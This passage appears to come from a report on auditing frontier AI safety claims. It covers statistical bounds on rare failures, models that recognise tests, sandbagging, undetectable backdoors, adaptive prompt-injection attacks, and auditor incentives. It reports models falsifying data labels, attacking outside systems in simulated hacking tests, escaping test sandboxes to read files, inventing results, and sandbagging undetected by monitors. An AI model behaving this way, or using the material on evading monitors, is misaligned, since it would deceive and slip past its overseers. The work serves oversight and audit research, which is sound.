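The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes were divided between them by chance, a gap at least that large would appear 37% of the time.

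The range for Model X matters to a regulator with a limit of 0.1%. The model's score is exactly 0.1%, but its failure rate on similar requests could be almost twice that. The developer could show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 0.1% only if the model had failed on at most 4 of the 10,000 requests.

A Bayesian interval gives the probability that the failure rate lies within a given range, which is probably what most readers have in mind. A 95% confidence bound comes from a method that is right at least 95% of the time, but that does not mean this particular bound has a 95% probability of being right. To calculate that probability, the auditor has to start with an opinion about which failure rates are likely. If the auditor initially treats all rates as equally likely, 25 clean trials give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 10.9%, close to the earlier 11.3%.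 An auditor who started out confident in the product would get a lower figure, but would have to defend that confidence.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers found decades ago that testing could not feasibly show whether software was as reliable as they required. Flight software typically had to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated that a system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

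Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could fix faults as they appeared and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run without failure for a time t₀. For that observer, the chance that the system will run without failure for a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is only one half.

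The same formula works for requests instead of hours. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million typical requests without a failure, then releases it to people who make a billion requests a day. They will make their first million requests in about 86 seconds, so the model has an even chance of failing in that time.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as a good record with earlier products. If a developer's last ten releases all met a safety requirement, and the next is a similar product, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of meeting the requirement too. The remaining 8% or so chance of failure is far too high for a catastrophic risk. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, so people have to rebuild some of their confidence in a system after every fix. AI developers change their models and filters often,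 and each change raises the same doubt about old test results.

Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a developer can send millions of short questions at once. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made much larger tests possible and that they had never set a fixed numerical limit. But they argued that once testing is cheap, confidence depends on other things, such as whether the program that marks the answers is trustworthy. For a language model, that program is the grader, and nobody can read three million replies to check for its mistakes.

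Long tasks are still expensive to run. At the median cost of $168 per run that AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, 299 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, and three million would cost about $500 million. Even well-funded auditors can therefore say very little about one-in-a-million failures in tasks that take a model 15 hours.

### Looking where failures are likely

Auditors can get more from each test by using stratified sampling to concentrate on dangerous subjects. They divide requests into groups, test each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of real use.

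Suppose 1% of requests to a model concern biology or chemistry, and the auditor tests 3,000 of those with no failures. The bound on the failure rate for that group is 0.1%. If failures could happen only there, the bound for all use would be 0.001%, a hundred times lower than from 3,000 tests spread over all requests. But the auditor would have to know that the other 99% of requests were safe. If the only evidence for that is another 3,000 clean tests, the bound for all use is about 0.1% again. Stratified sampling is therefore most useful for a claim about the risky group itself, such as "the model gives harmful help in fewer than 0.1% of biology and chemistry requests".

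Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original directly would take about 10,000 replies to find one harmful reply.

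Angell and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling of up to 10,000 replies per request and got matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They used five small open models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a frontier model. An auditor would also need access to a model's inner workings, which most outside evaluators do not get. The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it never produces some kind of harm that the original occasionally does, the estimate will probably be too low, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the sample.

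A test that asks each question once can miss harmful answers that a model gives when asked many times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests to each model. When they took only the single most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

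These figures depend on how accurately a program judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that error alone would make 63% of requests appear to have produced harm at least once. The much lower result for Olmo suggests that the program was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. But an auditor should still have people read the flagged replies before relying on such a figure.

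### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach looks at the tested prompts that came closest to causing a failure and uses them to predict what will happen with many more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, observed that a prompt the model refuses today may have a small chance of working each time someone sends it. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimated it either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer.

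The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small test, perhaps 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p does.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare a prompt with at least that score is.
4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters. For a product that will receive 100,000 such prompts, this is the worst prompt in 100,000.

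In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 makes the model fail one time in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 makes it fail one time in 10^5. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of five-sixths. According to the fitted line, it will shrink by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. A developer who had never seen the model fail could therefore estimate an exponent of about 4.2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 3.5 for the worst in 100,000, which would make the model fail about one time in 3,000.

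Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 computer-generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true answer 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single worst prompt came that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because a developer might release a model that it should have held back.

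Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than whether it gives useful help in any form. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues never used the method to forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require six. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, and unlike real attackers, their simulated ones didn't learn from failure. Because the line is fitted to only ten prompts, a few unusual ones can change its slope.

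In 2026, Angell and colleagues addressed some of these problems by combining importance sampling with a similar extrapolation to predict the average and worst-case harm from requests they had not tested. This let them use the chance of any harmful reply, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly used the chance of a single sentence. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may be little help in estimating the risk of another.

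*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measures rare events directly by sampling a model's internal activity, so it needs the same kind of access as importance sampling.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rare events using only the model's replies. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and so on for four steps, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. At each step, the method searches near the prompts that came closest to the rare event. The researchers applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and obtained estimates with as few as 200 queries.

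However, Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long answers in those two models, not dangerous help. Their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that strings together pieces of text, and changing the procedure changed the probabilities substantially. They state that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An auditor could use the results to compare two models under identical conditions, but not to tell a hospital how often either would fail.

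### Which inputs an opinion could cover

None of these calculations gives reasonable assurance by itself, because a 95% bound accounts only for chance in the sampling. The auditor must also be satisfied with the grader, the records and the version of the model. If those are sound, the strength of the opinion depends mainly on how the inputs were chosen.

| Evidence | Inputs it describes | Assurance it could support |
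|---|---|---|
| The auditor re-marks every reply in a test | That test set only | Reasonable |
| A random sample of last month's conversations | Last month's use | Reasonable, for failure rates above about 3/n |
| A random sample from a program that writes prompts | Prompts from that program | Reasonable, with the same limit |
| Prompts that experts wrote by hand | Those prompts only | Reasonable for the score, none for other prompts |
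| Importance sampling | The model's possible replies to the listed prompts | Limited, until someone validates it on frontier models |
| Extrapolation from the worst prompts | More prompts from the same source | Limited at most |

Handwritten prompts are the most common evidence in system cards. The 299-trial rule doesn't strictly apply to them, because an expert who writes 300 attacks hasn't drawn them at random. The expert may have thought of harder attacks than real users would, or missed an easy one. If none of the attacks succeeds, the result is still useful, but the auditor can't express what it implies for other attacks as a percentage.

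A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem. It also needs no correction for related prompts, provided the auditor picks each conversation separately rather than taking whole batches from the same user. The developer has to keep the conversations and let someone read them, which raises privacy questions that a test set does not. It must also include all its customers in the pool the auditor samples from, or the opinion has to name those left out.

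If an auditor read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations from March and found no harmful help, the bound would be 0.01%. Allowing for a grader that might catch only 66% of failures raises it to about 0.015%. The auditor could then sign something like this:

> In our opinion, Model X gave harmful help, under the published marking rules, in fewer than 0.02% of its conversations in March. We base this on a random sample of 30,000 conversations and a confidence level of about 95%. We express no opinion on later months or versions.

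If Model X had a billion conversations in March, up to 200,000 of them could have contained harmful help without making that opinion wrong.

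## Behaviour that testing cannot sample

That opinion about March depends on two conditions. The auditor drew the conversations at random from the use that the opinion describes, and the model behaved in them as it normally would, because they were ordinary use. Every 3/n bound needs both conditions. The evidence in a system card often fails to meet them, because somebody wrote the tests instead of sampling them from ordinary use, and the model may have recognised them as tests. Running more of these tests doesn't help, because even three million would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, which may differ from the rate in ordinary use.

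### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Evaluators usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that a task looks like a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, according to OpenAI's system card. The figure for GPT-5.5 at high effort was 27.7%.

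In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Allowing only for sampling error, Astra's true rate in that test is between about 0.1% and 0.3%. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

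Some arithmetic shows why that caution was reasonable. Suppose a model never fails a test it recognises, but fails 2% of the time when it treats a request as real. If it recognises half the tests, its measured failure rate is 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate.

A clean run also loses value when the model recognises tests. If it recognises a share a of them, only the rest provide information about real use, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a) × n). A clean run of 3,000 tests then supports a bound of 0.2% if the model recognised half of them, 2% if it recognised 95%, and no bound if it recognised them all.

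A model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it suspects it is being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the activations indicated that the model was considering whether it was in a test. The text showed awareness in 1.1% of individual turns and the activations in 6.8%, with another 9.4% unclear. An auditor who read only the text would have underestimated the rate per turn about sixfold.

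A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by suppressing the activations linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour then became more common in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness therefore explained some, but not all, of the improvement in its scores. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent cause, that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. But a score that depends on this recognition still overstates how well the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

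Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its reasoning, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the rate of 60 in 499 overstates the danger. However, the models in Anthropic's July incidents also wrote about a simulation while breaking into real systems.

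Developers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by building the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's use of earlier models, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another model simulated the computer's responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from a mixture of models.

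OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. An auditor can ask for any safety score to be recalculated without the runs in which a model mentions a test. If the score gets much worse, the model's recognition of tests probably accounts for part of the original score. If it doesn't, as here, the score could still be affected by tests the model recognised without saying so.

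A model's answers can also depend on who it thinks is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Auditors can no longer detect this by reading the models' reasoning, because newer models don't mention the person's identity there, as older ones sometimes did.

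### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is most serious in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score can let a developer release a model with weaker safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skilled people could detect it. In this exercise, run largely by AISI, one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

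| What the second team could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts, try different prompts, examine activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Train the models as well | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. Measurements of activations identified one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms and the team found the measurements hard to interpret. Training worked better. Every sandbagging model returned to full performance after the team trained it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. But some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

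That ambiguity matters less to an auditor than to someone trying to catch a dishonest model. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 30 of 200 bioweapons tasks, below the developer's threshold of 40, but it completes 90 after training on one example. The auditor can't tell whether the model was sandbagging or merely needed to see the expected format. Either way, 30 is well short of what the model can do, and the developer should not use it to justify weaker safeguards.

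Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in a model trained to underperform unless given a password than in one that underperforms because of its own goals. Training on tests where the model was already doing its best did not help, so an auditor needs correct answers to the kind of task on which the model is suspected of underperforming. For a novel weapon, it may be that nobody knows the correct answer or that nobody is willing to write it down. The study also covered only ten models, including a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method would detect deliberate underperformance.

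Developers now check for sandbagging before release. Anthropic had a grading model review 800 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the 3/n rule, the true share of suspicious transcripts could be up to about 0.4%. That estimate covers only sandbagging obvious enough to show in a transcript, and reading transcripts is one of the methods that failed in the AISI exercise.

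In a harder check, OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to see whether its monitors would notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could remain undetected. An auditor can therefore give little weight to a report from those monitors that finds no sandbagging, although the result is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being asked to. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

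### Triggers that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger, known only to whoever planted it. Random testing is nearly useless for finding one. If the trigger were a string of 20 letters, an auditor who tried a billion random 20-letter strings a day for a year would have about one chance in 55 quadrillion of finding it.

A random sample of real conversations would almost certainly miss the trigger as well. The bound on the failure rate calculated from that sample would still be correct, because the trigger would hardly ever occur in ordinary use. But somebody who knew the trigger could cause the failure at will.

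Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, an auditor has no practical way to find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

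| What the tester can see | Models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to the tester's own questions | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature in a practical time |
| The weights and the training data too | Two simple types: models built on random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard to solve |

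In the first case, a tester without the key can't find even one input on which the honest and dishonest classifiers disagree, because finding one would amount to forging a digital signature. The second result is stronger because it holds even when the tester can inspect everything, but researchers have proved it only for models far simpler than today's language models.

Both results assume that a dishonest party controls the training. An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that existing methods would probably detect such tampering. When a developer trains its own model, the theorem therefore matters mainly if the auditor suspects the developer, a rogue employee or a contractor with control over training.

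The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training method were guaranteed to produce classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, they could produce a second classifier that a small change to any input could fool, and no efficient test could tell the two apart.

The paper's remedies are meant to prevent or disable a backdoor without finding it. The trainer could prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers, though this requires much more computation and suits only standardised training. The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. Adding random noise to each input can help if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

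An auditor who has only tested a model can't honestly state that it has no backdoor. The auditor could state that the training records were complete, that two people had to approve each change to the training program, and that nobody had found signs of tampering.

### Attackers who search

Someone has to plant a hidden trigger, but ordinary models also have weaknesses that attackers can find by trial and error. An adaptive attacker uses each failed attempt to improve the next. The model's average failure rate matters little to such an attacker, who needs only one attack to work.

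Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the results depend on the choice of attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a code file. The first row below gives the chance that a fixed set of known attacks succeeds. The other rows count the scenarios in which an attack program built by Gray Swan, a security company, succeeded at least once.

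| Attacker, in coding tasks | Attempts per scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of known attacks | 15 | 0.3% |
| A program trained on the 40 test scenarios | 200 | 31 of 40 |
| A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 38 of 40 |
| The stronger version, with Anthropic's extra detectors on | 200 | 36 of 40 |

The first row used different scenarios and fewer attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Only the attacker changed between the second and third rows, and the share of individual attempts that succeeded rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. If an auditor had attested to 9.26% as the product's "attack success rate", that figure would have depended as much on Gray Swan's program as on Anthropic's product.

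The extra detectors cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still got through in 36 of 40 scenarios. The share of successful attempts matters more if a company quickly notices and blocks repeated attempts. If it doesn't, the number of scenarios in which the attacker got through matters more.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately favourable to the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and each failed attempt risks exposing them, so 38 of 40 should not be read as a forecast. The result on the fixed set is not a forecast either, and Anthropic warns that results on known attacks can give a false sense of security.

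An attack can prove that a weakness exists, but if it fails, it shows only that this attacker, with this much time and access, did not find one. An auditor can therefore attest to a result for a stated attacker with stated time and access, but no calculation can bound how well a cleverer attacker would do. In its tests with attackers who adapt during a conversation, OpenAI reports how the model's rate of resisting attacks changes with the number of attempts. Auditors could report this too, along with how many hours the attackers spent, what they knew about the safeguards, and whether their success rate was still rising when they stopped.

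### The wrong system, version or month

Every successful attack by the stronger program came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives requests when Fable 5.1's filters detect something resembling a cyberattack. In this test, the filters passed on about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A report on Fable 5.1 alone could therefore truthfully state that no attacks succeeded, even though the product as a whole failed in 38 of 40 scenarios. The test also doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests its filters passed to Opus 4.8.

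Treating a model's record as the product's record would be one of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn against. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and decision-making, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Several recent cases fit their account.

| What someone examined | What a reader might take it to describe | The difference |
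|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1's own answers | The product on sale | An older model answered many of the requests |
| An early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 | The released model | The early version was better at AI research |
| The released Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's most advanced model | Anthropic was already using a newer one |
| Test runs labelled "without thinking" | The model without its written reasoning | A changed default had switched the reasoning on |

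thezvi describes the second and third cases. METR received the early version to test, and its estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, concerned the newer internal model. A reader who wants to know what the company can do needs the second figure, while a customer choosing a product needs results for the released model. Neither can substitute for the other.

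The last case was an accident. Gray Swan had run some tests for earlier Anthropic system cards without specifying whether the model should reason before answering. Anthropic had changed the default for its latest models, so the runs were mislabelled. The weights could have matched exactly, so an auditor who compared only their hashes would not have noticed the error.

A review can also miss behaviour that is discovered only later. An outside tester saw Fable 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, then investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. A statement about Fable 5 that relied on the original review would have been wrong when it was made.

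Tests can also leave out whole kinds of use. Anthropic's automated audit ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, but the company acknowledges that few involved several AI agents working together or very long tasks. Running more investigations of the usual kind would not improve coverage of these uses.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Their remedy, which is close to the timetable Gomez and colleagues proposed for internal audit, includes automatic monitoring of settings and model behaviour that can change overnight. Such monitoring might have caught the changed default on the day it took effect, but it could not catch a change in an internal model that the auditor did not know about.

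### What can take the place of a sample

Deeper access lets an auditor look for the causes of bad behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward. Four teams then tried to discover the aim.

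| Access | Teams | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the training data | 3 | 3 |
| Only the ability to send the model messages | 1 | 0 |

The successful teams searched the training data and examined the model's internal workings, among other methods. The second group had only one team, so the difference could partly reflect skill or luck. The teams also knew they were looking for something, and, unlike Taylor and colleagues' exercise, this one included no benign models built to provoke false alarms. The exercise suggests that an auditor with deep access can find a hidden objective when there is one, but it gives little evidence of how often the same auditor would wrongly report one, or whether failing to find one means that none exists.

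Anthropic trained a program to translate its models' activations into ordinary language, and had Claude use it to look for places where a model's activations did not match its words. In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told a user that one strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs. The model had not run anything, and the translated activations described the claim as invented. In other transcripts, the activations suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so.

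This translation can expose a false statement that looks ordinary in the text. But another model produces the translation, which can be wrong, and Anthropic mostly applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. An auditor could use it to investigate a suspicion but not to calculate how often the model lies.

Continuous monitoring covers real use, so the auditor doesn't have to guess whether test behaviour will carry over. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo's approach suits a claim about what a model did last month, but Steinhardt's objection rules it out for claims about a model that nobody has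 used yet or a harm so severe that one occurrence is too many.

Monitoring also depends on what the monitor can see. OpenAI monitors Astra, including its written reasoning, whenever the model uses tools. But it found that this reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than the reasoning of earlier models did, and warned that if the trend continues, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. An auditor may be able to recognise a destructive act from the act itself, but needs the reasoning, or something else from inside the model, to distinguish deliberately poor research from an honest mistake.

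A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, combines these kinds of evidence. The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and states what supports each. The claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe might depend on the claims that it rarely attempts harmful actions, that monitors catch most attempts, and that staff can stop the rest in time. An auditor can check each part and whether the parts fail together. If a monitor misses 10% of attempts and a barrier fails to stop 10%, then 1% get past both when the failures are independent, but up to 10% could when the same skill defeats both.

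Anthropic updates an argument of this kind with each major model. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2's greater abilities weakened the third and fourth of the argument's main claims, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining support more than sufficient. thezvi broadly agreed, but worried that a company that reviews only the latest change will excuse each one and keep using the argument after it has stopped being credible. An auditor could counter this by periodically comparing the evidence with the original argument and having the developer write down in advance what result would defeat each claim.

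A safety argument cannot make up for missing evidence. If its first part relies on results from tests that the model may have recognised as such, the conclusion is also in doubt unless the other parts are strong enough to support it on their own.

### What an honest auditor writes

An auditor can deal with these problems by narrowing the claim, saying when the opinion expires, and disclaiming an opinion on the rest. For a product built on the invented Model X, the result might read:

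> In our opinion, the developer has fairly stated that the attack program described in Appendix A, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 12 of 40 scenarios against the product as customers used it on March 5. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 18% of runs, and we could not measure any suspicion of being tested that the reasoning did not mention. This opinion lapses on June 5, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, filters, system prompt, default settings or backup model. We express no opinion on other attackers, on models that the developer uses only internally, or on whether the model has hidden triggers or conceals its abilities.

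The expiry conditions work only if the developer has to report the product changes that trigger them. The expiry date guards against changes that nobody reports. The three-month period is a judgement, and a product that changes weekly might need a shorter one. New knowledge can also make an opinion misleading even when the product hasn't changed, so the auditor might add that the opinion lapses if a stronger attack program becomes available.

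Some people would say that the auditor shouldn't sign at all. The second paragraph contains the questions that matter most for a catastrophe, and many readers will never reach it. If a company announced that it had "passed an independent audit", investors or legislators would assume that somebody had checked for the dangers the auditor expressly excluded. A lawyer could later cite the opinion as proof of the company's good faith. On this view, even a limited signature lends credibility to safety claims that nobody can check, while a refusal to sign would be hard to misread.

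The argument for signing is that if the auditor refuses, the developer's own statement is the only one available. A hospital deciding whether to connect the product to its records would benefit from knowing that a capable attacker broke through in 12 of 40 scenarios, even if uncertainty about hidden triggers remains. The audit may also uncover a mislabelled setting or an older model running under the product's name. Finally, a public disclaimer puts pressure on the developer to provide better access next time, which quietly turning down the work does not.

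Whether an auditor should refuse to attest or attest with a disclaimer can depend on the claim. The auditor should refuse to attest that a model "does not sandbag", "has no backdoor" or "will behave in use as it did in testing", because qualifying these statements does not supply the evidence they lack. The auditor can attest to a result against a named attacker if the disclaimer appears beside the result, in the same type size, and the contract forbids the developer to quote one without the other.

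## Whether the auditor's signature can be trusted

An auditor who writes such a guarded opinion may not be hired again. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it the next year. Reporting a serious failure puts that income at risk, and a reputation for leniency attracts clients.

An audit opinion can mislead the public even if nobody lies. Suppose three auditors honestly disagree about whether a developer that ran one test late has "substantially complied" with its framework. If the developer talks to all three before hiring one, it can pick the one who thinks it has. The public then reads a sincere opinion without learning what the other two auditors thought.

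The usual argument for trusting auditors is that they have reputations to protect, since companies should stop paying for a signature that readers no longer believe. This argument holds only if readers eventually find out which opinions were wrong and clients care whether readers believe the report. A company that needs an audit only to satisfy a legal duty may prefer a cheap and lenient one.

### A trial with polluting factories

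The best evidence comes from a two-year randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

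Under strict rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical plant in the study, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

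1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

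Back-checks can strongly deter an auditor from inventing readings, even if each reading has only a 20% chance of being repeated. If an auditor invents ten readings and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one is repeated is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the other plants without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

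| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that 7% of those plants broke the dust limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement came from the arrangements rather than from hiring more honest people.

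The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extreme plants, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants had good reason to react, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An honest audit might change an AI developer's behavior much less if the worst consequence is a fine the company can easily afford.

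The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the incentive had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. With a flat fee but no random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and without back-checks they could offer a bribe.

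They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. In AI, a second team could repeat a test, or re-mark 100 of the 500 replies that an auditor had checked, just as the engineers repeated a reading. It could not check a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" in this way, because two honest teams might disagree, so the trial is better evidence for reforming audits of figures than for reforming audits of overall verdicts.

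### What changed after Enron

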